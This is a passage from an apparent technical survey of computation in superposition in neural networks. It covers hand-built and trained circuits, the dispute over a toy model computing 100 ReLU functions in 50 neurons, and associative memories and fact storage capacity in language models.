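This happens so early because the small networks share neurons. Each large neuron holds copies from about 13 small networks but has only one bias, so its cutoff applies to the sum of all their errors. One active network shifts an inactive network's reading by at most a sixth, which is below the cutoff of ¼. But by a rough calculation, the errors from all 13 typically total about 0.2 to 0.25, even with one network active. Using more copies doesn't help, because each neuron then holds more small networks and adds up more of their errors, and the averaging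 over copies happens only after the ReLU.

The researchers concluded that it was already hard to fit about 2n/w small networks, or 500 at this size, without errors taking over in the first few layers. Giving each network its own neurons would fit n/w, or 250. More active error correction might keep the computation stable for longer, but they thought adding many more independent small networks would be very difficult. Correction layers of the kind used for Boolean circuits could clean the on-indicators, which have only two correct values, but couldn't clean the rotating vectors unless the designer restricted the angles to a fixed set.

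The sizes were also too small for the design to show much benefit. One of the researchers estimated that it works only when T(w/n)² is below about 0.004. For n = 1,000 and w = 4, that gives T = 250, the same number that dedicated neurons allow. The limit on T grows as n², so the advantage over dedicated neurons is about 0.004 × n/w. With w still at 4, a layer of 10,000 neurons could hold ten times as many small networks as dedicated neurons allow, and a layer of 100,000 could hold a hundred times as many.

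Rotations can also be done with less computation. The set of active networks never changes in this task, so a designer could store the on-indicators once and copy them from layer to layer instead of recalculating them. The researchers did not do this because they were testing a method meant for any small networks, including ones where earlier results determine what to compute next. They suspect that language models rely on computations that are shallower and less independent than these.

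### A design without errors for one active network

Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, showed that n²/w² small networks can fit with no error if exactly one is active. The design divides the n neurons into n/w blocks of w neurons and assigns each small network a different ordered pair of blocks. With 1,000 neurons and w = 4, there are 250 blocks and 250² = 62,500 pairs.

The small network (3, 7) receives its input in block 3. Its first weight matrix connects block 3 to block 7, so block 7 computes the network's first layer. Its second weight matrix connects block 7 back to block 3, and the computation alternates between the two blocks until it finishes. Between any two layers, each w-by-w piece of the large weight matrix belongs to exactly one small network. A large negative bias switches off every block except the one in use.

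The large network therefore has to record which pair is active. The simplest record uses one neuron per block for each member of the pair, with only the active block's neuron on, which would take 2n/w extra neurons. But the member that only switches off the other blocks can use a binary code of log₂(n/w) neurons. Each digit where a block's code differs from the active one adds to that block's negative bias. The other member still needs one neuron per block, because it also sets the small network's own biases. The two members swap roles at each layer, so the total width is n + n/w + log₂(n/w). In the example that is 1,258 neurons, counting the logarithm as 8.

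The design needs two more layers than the small networks have, to load the input and unload the output. For small networks with six layers, 62,500 is about 60% of the limit from counting parameters at this width. Gibson tested an earlier version, without the binary code, on 16,384 random small networks eight neurons wide, in a layer of 1,024 neurons with 256 extra. The test covered only one layer, which is enough to validate the bouncing because each layer's output has the same format as its input.

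The design fails as soon as two small networks are active. If (3, 7) and (5, 9) both run, block 7 receives stray signals from block 5 through the weights of the unrelated network (5, 7), and block 9 receives stray signals from block 3 in the same way. This happens for nearly every pair of small networks, so making the layer wider doesn't help. The design is therefore close to an efficient lookup of one stored network at a time, and it doesn't address the interference between simultaneous computations that makes the general problem hard.

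A commenter also pointed out that when only one network is active, a trick could make any capacity figure meaningless. The map that feeds inputs into the large network could attach a code containing all the active small network's weights, and the large network could be a general-purpose emulator that runs whatever weights it receives. The number of small networks would then no longer depend on n²/w², because their weights would be stored in the input map, whose size isn't counted. Gibson's design does not do this, since its input holds only the names of two blocks, but the trick shows that the input format needs rules. The commenter suggested allowing only a short binary code for the active network. Gibson agreed that the objection was good and added that making the small networks very deep relative to the large network's width would partly guard against the trick, since their weights wouldn't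 fit in the activations.

Gibson insists on zero error because a small change to a neural network's input can grow greatly by the time it reaches the output, and any proof that permits noise between layers must allow for the largest possible growth. That allowance goes into the constants that growth rates leave out. Gibson therefore prefers designs that work perfectly on most inputs and fail completely on the rest, because they give concrete numbers. The rotation test supports this. With one active network, n²/(z²w²) is 62,500 at that size, but the errors grew out of control with 557 networks.

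## The dispute over 100 ReLU functions in 50 neurons

Hand-built networks prove that weights for computing in superposition exist, but training might never produce them. In January 2025, a small trained network seemed to have learned such weights, since it computed 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. By July 2026, follow-up work had concluded that this network probably wasn't computing in superposition, but that a change to its training probably makes it do so. Stefan Heimersheim co-authored all three main papers, so the dispute is largely a group of researchers correcting its own earlier interpretation.

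### The model and its baseline

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the model as a test case for parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Each of its 100 inputs is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

The network assigns each input a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries the resulting vector past the neurons, which read from it and add their results to it. Output i is read from the final vector along input i's direction. The residual connection supplies the xᵢ part of the target, which leaves the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions.

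The obvious design gives one neuron each to 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50. An active input x is positive half the time, and an ignored function then has an error of x. The mean of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the mean squared error of an ignored function is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, or 0.1667, when its input is active. The 50 computed functions have no error, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833.

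The trained network did better than this, and it seemed to treat all 100 functions alike, spreading each over several neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that this solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

### How the residual connection changes the task

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the random directions. Let E be the matrix whose columns are the 100 directions. The network's output is

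Eᵀ(Ex + what the neurons add) = EᵀEx + (the neurons' contribution).

The matrix EᵀE lists the overlap between every pair of directions. If the directions were all at right angles, it would be the identity matrix I, and the residual connection would return x exactly. Random directions overlap slightly, so EᵀE = I − M, where M is a "mixing matrix" with zeros on its diagonal. To hit the target, the neurons must contribute

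x + ReLU(x) − (I − M)x = ReLU(x) + Mx.

Suppose the directions of inputs 7 and 12 overlap by 0.03, and only input 7 is active, with the value 1. The residual connection adds 1 to output 7 and a stray 0.03 to output 12. The neurons then have to add 1 to output 7 (the ReLU term) and −0.03 to output 12 (the mixing term). In 1,000 dimensions, typical overlaps are about 1/√1000, or 0.032.

The original network is therefore equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained on the target ReLU(x) + Mx. This let Bhagat and colleagues test any M they chose. A random M reproduced the original pattern of losses, and a random symmetric M matched it almost exactly.

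With M = 0, the loss no longer beat the 0.0833 baseline on sparse inputs. One experiment tested whether the mixing term only helped the network find a solution that it would then keep. When a network trained with mixing continued training on clean labels, its loss immediately rose to the baseline. In networks trained with random mixing matrices, whose entries had a standard deviation σ between 0 and 0.08, the loss fell as σ rose to about 0.03, then climbed again.

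The trained network's weights also suggested that M mattered. The neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the 50 strongest directions of M, and their overlap with M's directions dropped sharply after about the fiftieth. The strength of M's directions declines smoothly, so the cutoff comes from the number of neurons. The researchers also built weights from M alone by factorising it into two matrices and using the one without negative entries as the input weights. This untrained network beat the baseline over a range of σ, but its loss was higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse.

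Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully determine how the network works.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

A rough calculation explains most of why adding a term to the target makes the task easier. When an input has one active feature and that feature is positive, the target is the linear map (I + M)x, and a layer without biases also responds linearly. The layer's response passes through 50 neurons, so it can match the map in at most 50 of 100 independent directions.

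If M is 0, the map is equally strong in every direction, so the layer loses half of the total whichever 50 directions it keeps. Its squared error is then at least 0.0833 for any choice of weights, which means no layer of this kind can beat the baseline on clean labels when only one feature is active. A nonzero M makes some directions stronger and others weaker, so the layer can keep the stronger ones.

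Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained input weights were mostly non-negative. If none are negative, the calculation gives a loss of about 0.065 for the original embedding. The forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the trained network reached about 0.06. For a random symmetric M, the calculated loss is roughly (0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²)/6, which is lowest at σ ≈ 0.028, close to the measured turning point near 0.03. Beyond that point, increasing σ adds more loss on negative inputs, where the target is Mx and the neurons are off, than the layer saves by using the strong directions.

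The gain therefore comes from fitting a linear term. The network shared neurons between features, and each feature got about 70% of its correct response, but on the ReLU functions alone this sharing did no better than ignoring half of them.

The forum version also explains why the advantage over the baseline had seemed not to depend on sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Networks trained on inputs that are active at least 20% of the time learn a different solution, which computes half the functions and approximates the rest with a constant offset. This solution also beats the baseline on dense inputs.

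### Why squared error does not reward sharing

The same problem affects many toy models of superposition. Linda Linsefors and a co-author (2026) analysed it in a post, where they call mean squared error "unusually bad" for training such models. In one of their examples, two neurons store three features, only one of which is active at a time. Dropping a feature gives an error of 1 on a third of inputs, so the average error is 1/3.

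The three features can instead share the neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If the read-offs are scaled by a, the active feature reads a and the other two read −a/2. The total squared error is (1 − a)² + a²/2, which is lowest at a = 2/3, where it equals 1/3, the same as when one feature is dropped. Linsefors and the co-author suspected that with one active feature, all arrangements that use every neuron give the same error. The direction count above confirms this for any number of features, provided the read-offs are fitted to the arrangement.

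When different arrangements have equal loss, other factors determine which one the network learns. One factor is probably that, in a ReLU layer, shared codes with negative weights let a negative input activate neurons that should stay off. Using one neuron per feature avoids this. In the post's experiments, which had no ReLU, squared error produced no consistent arrangement, and the directions of different features often nearly coincided.

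The two arrangements no longer have equal loss when the error is raised to the fourth power. Dropping a feature still gives a loss of 1/3, because 1⁴ is 1. The shared arrangement gives a loss of (1 − a)⁴ + a⁴/8, which is 1/27 at a = 2/3, or one ninth as much. The difference arises because the fourth power penalizes one large error far more than several small ones.

Squared error did produce superposition in the storage experiments by Elhage and colleagues. But their networks applied a ReLU after each read-off, which removes the interference in the 120-degree arrangement when only one feature is active. The compressed computation model has no ReLU on its outputs, so all the interference remains.

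### Training on the fourth power of the error

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the model's designers, responded to Bhagat and colleagues' result by suggesting a loss that penalizes outliers more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the residual connection, so M was 0 and the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each input was active with probability 0.02, so on average two were active at a time. They trained 50 neurons without biases on the L⁴ loss, the mean fourth power of the error.

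To see whether the network had dropped any features, they measured each feature's error separately and divided the standard deviation of the 100 errors by their mean. If half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors, this ratio is 1. Training on squared error gave 0.999. Training on the fourth power of the error gave 0.031, and all the exponents they tried above 2 (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8) gave between 0.028 and 0.046. Repeating the training from other random starting weights changed these values by at most 0.003.

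Each feature had large positive input weights, around 0.34, to five to seven neurons, and small negative ones, around −0.02, to the others. The researchers call each such set of five to seven neurons a codeword, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. If a feature with a six-neuron codeword is active alone with the value 0.5, those six neurons each output 0.17, while the others receive −0.01 and stay off. If the value is −0.5, the six neurons are off and the others each output 0.01, which is close to the correct answer of 0. Two codewords share about 0.6 neurons on average, which keeps interference low.

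The output weights nearly invert the input weights. To check that the set of neurons identifies a feature, the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. In every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the strongest output switched to the second feature.

They then rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers. Two were weights, one for neurons in a feature's codeword and one for all other neurons. The third scaled the output weights, which they computed by inverting the input weights. They also tried codewords they had designed themselves.

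| Network | L⁴ loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Designed codewords of five neurons with small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords of five neurons, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| Half the functions exact, rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The choice of codewords hardly matters as long as they overlap little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the network as an empirical instance of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The resemblance is loose because the trained network computes continuous ReLU functions in one layer and has no correction step.

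The three numbers leave about a tenth of the loss unexplained. The large input weights vary, and making them equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much when every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so this can't be the only reason they vary. The output weights also differ slightly from an exact inverse, in ways the researchers could not interpret.

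The solution doesn't depend on leaving out the random embedding. With the embedding restored but no residual connection, the codewords and the loss were nearly the same. A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same codes.

### A larger comparison of the two losses

Borobia and colleagues compared the losses in a separate set of 400 small networks. One of their measures is the largest number of features that can be active while a read-off with a cutoff still correctly shows whether each feature is present, even in the worst case. The table gives this number, rounded down to a whole number, for networks with twice as many features as neurons.

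| Neurons | Trained on squared error | Untrained random code | Trained on the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 200 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 400 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

Squared error gives the worst result at every width, because it leaves some features with directions too short to read. Fourth-power error gives the best, but an untrained random code comes fairly close. Before rounding, the trained code's lead over the untrained one shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400, possibly because the largest networks got the same number of training steps as the smallest.

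When the researchers froze a random code and trained only the output weights, the measure stayed near the untrained level. It had to, since it depends only on the code, but this means the gain comes from how training arranges the input weights. Low average interference, by contrast, is not evidence of learning, since random codes have it too.

### A trained network that resembles a Bloom filter

Gibson, whose ping-pong design computes one small network at a time without error, also studied what networks learn through training. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026), a one-layer ReLU network receives a few tokens (the units of text that language models process), each with a random positive strength, from a vocabulary much larger than the layer. The network must divide its output probability equally among the tokens present, whatever their strengths, and give the others none.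 The loss compares probability distributions rather than using squared error.

A Bloom filter is a standard data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Each item has a few fixed positions in a list of bits, called its hash, and adding the item sets those bits to 1. An item counts as present if all its bits are 1. The filter never misses an item that is present, but it gives a false positive when other items have set all the bits of an absent one.

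The trained network's input weights also came in two groups, which gave each token a sparse set of neurons, its hash. The large output weights followed exactly the same pattern. For the inputs that Gibson inspected, the neurons in the hash of at least one present token had nearly equal values, whether one token or several had contributed. This step is nonlinear because it turns a sum of strengths into a record of which neurons are in any present token's hash. The outputs then measure how much of each token's hash the record covers.

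The network's errors are the kind expected from a Bloom filter. On rare inputs, the hashes of the present tokens together covered the hash of an absent token, and the network gave that token the same probability as the present ones. Tokens whose hashes were covered in all but one position got much smaller probabilities, all of similar size. Overlap between the hashes of present tokens helps because they then mark fewer neurons, whereas other designs try to keep the overlap between active features small.

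Gibson could not explain why the probabilities are so even, since the calculated contributions of the weights predict more variation than the network shows. There is also no evidence that language models use such filters. Gibson expects the rate of false positives to fall much faster with width than the interference on linear read-offs does.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this network the first example of computation in superposition to arise through training. But Elhage and colleagues had already trained networks with shared neurons to compute absolute values, and Newgas had trained such networks to compute ANDs.

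### What counts as evidence

Beating a baseline is evidence of computation in superposition only if the target contains only the functions in question and sharing neurons is the only way to beat the baseline. The original model failed the first condition because its target included the mixing term. On clean labels, no layer can beat the baseline on squared error with one active feature, so the model could not have passed any test based on that measure.

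Evenly spread errors aren't enough either, because a network can perform equally badly on all features. The original model's errors were fairly even, but its responses were about 70% of the right size. The L⁴ network has even errors and a loss 26 times lower than the best design without sharing. The rebuilt networks strengthen the case by showing that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce nearly all of the performance. The swap test is narrower, since it mainly checks that the output weights recognise codewords.

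The number of functions a network computes also depends on how much error is acceptable. The L⁴ network's response to a single positive input is about 0.81 times the correct value, because smaller outputs reduce interference on the inactive features. An input of 1 therefore gives an error of about 0.19 even without interference from other features. By comparison, the straight line x/2 + ¼ is never more than 0.25 from ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. Under the theory's ε-linear standard, the network could count as computing 100 functions only if ε were at least 0.19. As Shi and colleagues note, neither the codewords nor the low loss guarantees a limit on the error for every input.

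## Storing and looking up facts

A language model that completes "The capital of France is" turns a stored key, the combination of France and capital, into a stored answer, Paris. This lookup avoids most of the difficulties that limit other computation in superposition. The model needs only one fact at a time, so other lookups cause little interference. One layer can be enough, so errors need not build up from layer to layer. The network can also tolerate inaccurate readouts, because the correct answer only has to score higher than the alternatives. Of the computations done in superposition, lookup comes closest to the capacity limit obtained by counting weights, and researchers studied it long before language models existed.

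### Associative memories

The Willshaw network is an associative memory, which returns a stored pattern when it receives a related one. It connects n input neurons to n output neurons through weights that are either 0 or 1. Each pattern has only k active neurons. To store a pair of patterns, the network sets the weight between every active input and every active output to 1. To recall the output, it switches on each output neuron whose weights from all the active inputs are 1. Like a Bloom filter, it can give false positives but never misses a neuron that should be on.

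Each pair sets k² of the n² weights to 1, so after about 0.69 × n²/k² pairs (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), half of the weights are 1. A neuron that should be off then switches on with probability 1/2ᵏ. If k is log₂ n, this happens to about one neuron per recall. Specifying an output pattern takes roughly k·log₂ n bits, which is k², so the network stores about 0.69 bits per weight. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) gives the same figure and notes that it is much higher than for most associative memories. With 1,024 neurons, k is 10 and the network holds about 7,300 pairs, or seven per output neuron. At this size, a pattern takes somewhat fewer than k² bits to specify, so the network actually stores about 0.54 bits per weight.

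The Hopfield network (1982) stores dense patterns, in which each neuron is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The weight between two neurons is the number of patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. Starting from a damaged pattern, each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input until the network settles, ideally on the original pattern. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, put the limit at about 0.14 patterns per neuron. At that limit, a thousand neurons hold about 140 patterns with a few wrong entries. To recall every pattern without errors, they can hold only about 72. The 140 patterns contain 140,000 bits, stored in half a million distinct weights, or 0.28 bits per weight. More precise weights don't help, according to *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020), but sparse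 patterns do. Fusi (2021) reviews the theory of why in *Memory capacity of neural network models*.

The Hopfield network fails when unrelated patterns together outweigh the right one. Its updates reduce an energy, which each stored pattern lowers by the square of its overlap with the current state. With 1,000 neurons, a perfect match lowers the energy by 1,000², or a million, while an unrelated pattern lowers it by about 1,000. A thousand unrelated patterns therefore contribute about as much as the match. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power q, which increases the match's contribution relative to the others. The number of patterns the network can store then grows as n^(q−1), where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons and no errors, their formula gives about 24,000 patterns for q = 3 and 4.8 million for q = 4. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage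 capacity* (2017) proved that an exponential function gives a capacity exponential in the number of neurons.

This does not get around the limit from counting parameters, because the network must store the patterns to compare its state with them. Krotov and Hopfield show that their memory corresponds to a network with one hidden layer, where each hidden neuron's weights are one stored pattern. The 4.8 million patterns far outnumber the 1,000 neurons that display the result, but storing them takes 4.8 million hidden neurons and 4.8 billion weights, one for each bit.

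Multiplying out the power removes the hidden neurons but stores the patterns in other weights instead. For q = 4, the energy becomes a sum over groups of four neurons with a separate weight for each group, or about 41 billion weights for 1,000 neurons. In *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) propose that the brain might hold such weights in astrocytes, cells that wrap around the connections between neurons. Their model stores more patterns per computing unit as it grows, but K patterns of n bits still need on the order of Kn parameters.

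*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a version whose capacity grows exponentially even with the number of hidden neurons, because patterns share those neurons. By the counting argument, nobody could choose all of these patterns freely. Twenty on-or-off hidden neurons have about a million combinations, but only 20 sets of weights determine all the resulting patterns. In this respect the patterns are more like combinations of stored features than unrelated facts.

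### Fact-storing layers in transformers

In a language model, the keys and answers are directions in activation space. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) starts with a single matrix that stores F facts. The matrix is the sum of the outer products of each fact's answer direction and key direction. Multiplying it by a key returns the right answer plus a small amount of every other answer.

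If the directions are random and have d entries, each wrong fact's key and answer both overlap with the right ones by about 1/√d, so the fact adds about 1/d to the correct answer's score. The signs are random, so F wrong facts add a total of about √F/d. With d = 1,000 and F = 10,000, this noise is about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. The matrix can therefore store up to about d² facts, or one per weight, ignoring logarithmic factors.

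A layer of n ReLU neurons can store about nd facts. Its input weights are random, and its output weights make it behave approximately like a dense associative memory, which weights each answer by a power of the overlap between its key and the input. Cubing an overlap of 0.03 reduces it to about 0.00003, so the layer can store many more facts before they interfere. Nichani and colleagues put an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, before the neurons. It picks out the subject and the relation from text with many irrelevant words and passes their sum to the neurons. In experiments, they counted a set of facts as stored when accuracy reached 99%, and the number of stored facts grew linearly with total parameters across many model shapes. Within limits, attention weights could store facts in place of neuron weights.

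The experiments support the theory better than the proof does. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proven parameter count exceeds the counting limit by a factor of about log¹¹ F. For a million facts, this factor is more than a trillion with natural logarithms.

Dugan and colleagues removed this factor with a two-stage design. They give each answer a short code, a list of numbers made by random projection, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the key. Fixing one set of weights at random makes the output linear in the other set. Producing the right first number for all F keys then means solving F linear equations, which is generally possible with at least F adjustable weights. They repeat this for each number in the code, and a final matrix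 expands the code into the answer's direction. The design needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the 2024 construction, but training produces layers about 20 times smaller still.

A layer can store every fact correctly and still fail inside a transformer, because attention delivers an imperfect key. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, therefore study the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the closest wrong one. Their design also multiplies two random weighted sums in each neuron, then stores each fact as the product of its answer and the resulting pattern of activations. For random directions, the margin is at least

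1 − C·√(F ln F/(nd)),

where C is a constant. If C were 1, a layer with d = 1,000 and 1,000 neurons would reach a margin of zero at about 88,000 facts. Requiring a margin of one half would reduce this to about 25,000. When the researchers put trained layers into a transformer, accuracy lagged until the margin was well above zero, even though the layers already stored all the facts. Their best variant of the design needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer on its own, and at most 3 times as many inside a transformer.

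These results take the key and answer directions as given and don't count the parameters that produce them. They also cover only one layer, and the main guarantees assume random directions. For clustered directions, Garcia and colleagues prove a weaker bound with penalties that depend on how crowded the keys and answers are.

### How many bits a parameter stores

To measure storage directly, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work and the other details are random, so each biography contains about 47 bits. They calculated from the models' accuracy that the weights must contain at least about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 million parameters hold the details of about four million people.

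The result required each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When the training text contained seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for facts seen 100 times dropped by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Storing the trained weights with 8 bits each did not affect capacity, but storing them with 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

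Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and a model can only compress it by memorizing it. If a trained model's predictions compress a sequence to 300 bits, its weights must store the other 404. They trained each model on increasingly large sets until the total number of memorized bits stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Training may not find the best weights, so these figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold.

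*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the test by retraining an existing small model and got 3.95 bits per parameter. It also measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a different test, in which small transformers memorised random labels, and the transformers stored far less.

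| Memory | What it stores | Bits per weight or parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Willshaw network, large-n limit | Sparse random patterns | 0.69 |
| Hopfield network | Dense random patterns | 0.28 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Random token sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
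| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

The spread shows there is no universal constant, but 2 to 4 bits per weight is a reasonable estimate for language models after long training. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a square matrix for 10,000 neurons would hold 200 to 360 million bits. A fact with 100,000 possible answers takes 16.6 bits, so the matrix could store 12 to 22 million facts, more than a thousand per neuron. The counting argument allowed about 17 million ANDs for the same matrix at 8 bits per weight. Fact lookup in trained networks can therefore reach the n² scale, unlike the multilayer rotation test.

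Released models also seem to store facts at a steady rate. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning scores had improved. The test doesn't measure bits, and its estimate of any one model's size can be off by a factor of three, but the lack of improvement over time is consistent with a fixed storage limit.

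### Recognising pairs of names

A toy network from 2026 shows how neurons can share a lookup task. It takes a first name and a last name and has to recognise eight famous athletes. Each name has its own input, and wrong combinations, such as Peyton Ruth, should give "not famous". The obvious design has eight neurons, one for each athlete.

The first network, built by hand, has six neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes, and three neurons cover each athlete. A neuron has a weight of 1 on the first and last names of its athletes and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only if it receives both a first and a last name on its list. The network outputs "famous" when at least three neurons are on.

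| Input | Neurons that receive both names | Votes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Famous |
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | None | 0 | Not famous |

The neurons encode a three-digit binary number for each athlete. Neurons 1 to 3 each stand for one digit being 1, and neurons 4 to 6 each stand for one digit being 0. A first and a last name get three votes only if all their digits match. With N athletes, the design needs 2·log₂ N neurons, or 12 for 64 athletes and 40 for about a million.

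A six-neuron network trained on the task learned a mixture of methods. A couple of neurons added evidence for famous names in this way. Others worked in pairs and added evidence against wrong combinations. Each first name adds a number to the pair's score, and the matching last name subtracts the same number. For example, if Babe has +1, Ruth has −1 and Peyton has +2, then Babe Ruth gives 0, while Peyton Ruth gives 1. One neuron computes ReLU(score) and the other ReLU(−score), so any nonzero score, which indicates a mismatch, turns one of them on.

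The researchers then built a second network by hand that uses only this method. Two neurons are enough for any number of athletes, provided that no name occurs in two pairs. But if the list contains Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson, the two scores in each pair must cancel, so Jordan and Johnson get the same score, and so do Michael and Magic. The network would then also accept "Magic Jordan".

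Both designs store the list in their weights. For about a million athletes, they give each of the two million names a 20-digit code, or about 42 million bits in total. The first network spreads the digits over 40 neurons and uses about 84 million simple weights, half of which mirror the other half. The second packs all 20 digits into a single weight, which a partner neuron repeats with the opposite sign. Both can use so few neurons because each name has its own input, which makes the first weight matrix very large. The second design also needs precise weights. Random noise of about 10% of each weight reduced the accuracy of a trained two-neuron network, though further training restored it. With a million athletes, neighbouring scores differ by about one part in a million, so even very slight interference between names would cause mistakes.

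The two-neuron network also shows only whether a name is famous. It outputs zero for every famous name, so a later layer cannot tell Babe Ruth from Peyton Manning. The six-neuron network produces a different pattern for each athlete, which a model would need to look up the athlete's sport. The researchers expect larger networks to use such patterns but have not yet looked for them there.

### Why lookup resisted reverse-engineering

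In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah of Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to a few early fully connected layers, which act on the last token of the name. After these layers, a linear read-off could identify the sport, but the researchers could not explain how the neurons performed the lookup.

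They tested whether individual neurons directly combine the tokens of a name, as neurons in the handcrafted network do, and found evidence against it. They found only partial support for another idea, in which earlier layers turn each name into an almost random code and later layers map the codes to sports. They also suggested a more general reason for the failure, which is that an athlete's sport mostly doesn't follow from the name, so a lookup has no meaningful intermediate steps to find. The counting argument is consistent with this, since no description of an arbitrary table can be much shorter than the table.

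Later work has explained more about how lookup could work than about how particular models do it. Garcia and colleagues proved that any such layer is equivalent to an associative memory. Its output is an average of its outputs on stored examples, weighted by each example's similarity to the current input. The equivalence holds for any sufficiently varied set of examples, including ones the network never saw, so it can't be used to identify which facts the network memorised. The same group also edited facts in a one-layer transformer by replacing its whole fact-storing layer. This method doesn't require understanding individual neurons, but it only works if the facts are stored in a layer that can be replaced.

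The evidence on where models store facts is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the fully connected layers stored 1.5 times as much random data as adapters of about the same size on attention, and over four times as much in a larger model. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no fully connected layers still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared often enough in training.

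### Do shared answers explain it?

The paper on the rotation test offers two tentative explanations for how language models memorise so much. Lookups may be much shallower than the rotation circuits, and many different lookups return the same answer. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so they might use the same neurons.

The theory supports depth as the explanation. The fact-storing designs all use one hidden layer, and the errors that ruined the rotation test come mostly from the second layer onwards. Pythia's lookups seem to involve several layers, so lookups in real models may be deeper than the theory assumes, but errors still have far fewer steps in which to grow than in a long calculation.

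Nichani and colleagues proved that perfect recall takes at least log₂ D bits per fact, where D is the number of possible answers for the fact's relation. A million facts with a million possible answers need at least about 20 bits each. With only 1,000 possible answers, each shared by about 1,000 facts, they still need about 10 bits each. Cutting the number of answers a thousandfold therefore only halves the minimum storage, because the network must still record which answer each key leads to.

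In the simplest memories, capacity falls when many facts share an answer. When all answers differ, a wrong fact interferes weakly because its key and its answer both overlap little with the right ones. When 1,000 keys lead to "Paris", their answers overlap completely, so only the difference between keys limits interference. With d = 1,000, the keys' combined interference on the score for "Paris" is about √(1,000/1,000) = 1, as large as the signal. The transformer construction by Nichani and colleagues therefore requires at least about as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

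Regularities in the data can save more storage, because a model doesn't need to separately store an answer it can infer from something it already knows. But models can also memorise a great deal without regularities. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, models stored over 3 bits per parameter from sequences of random tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

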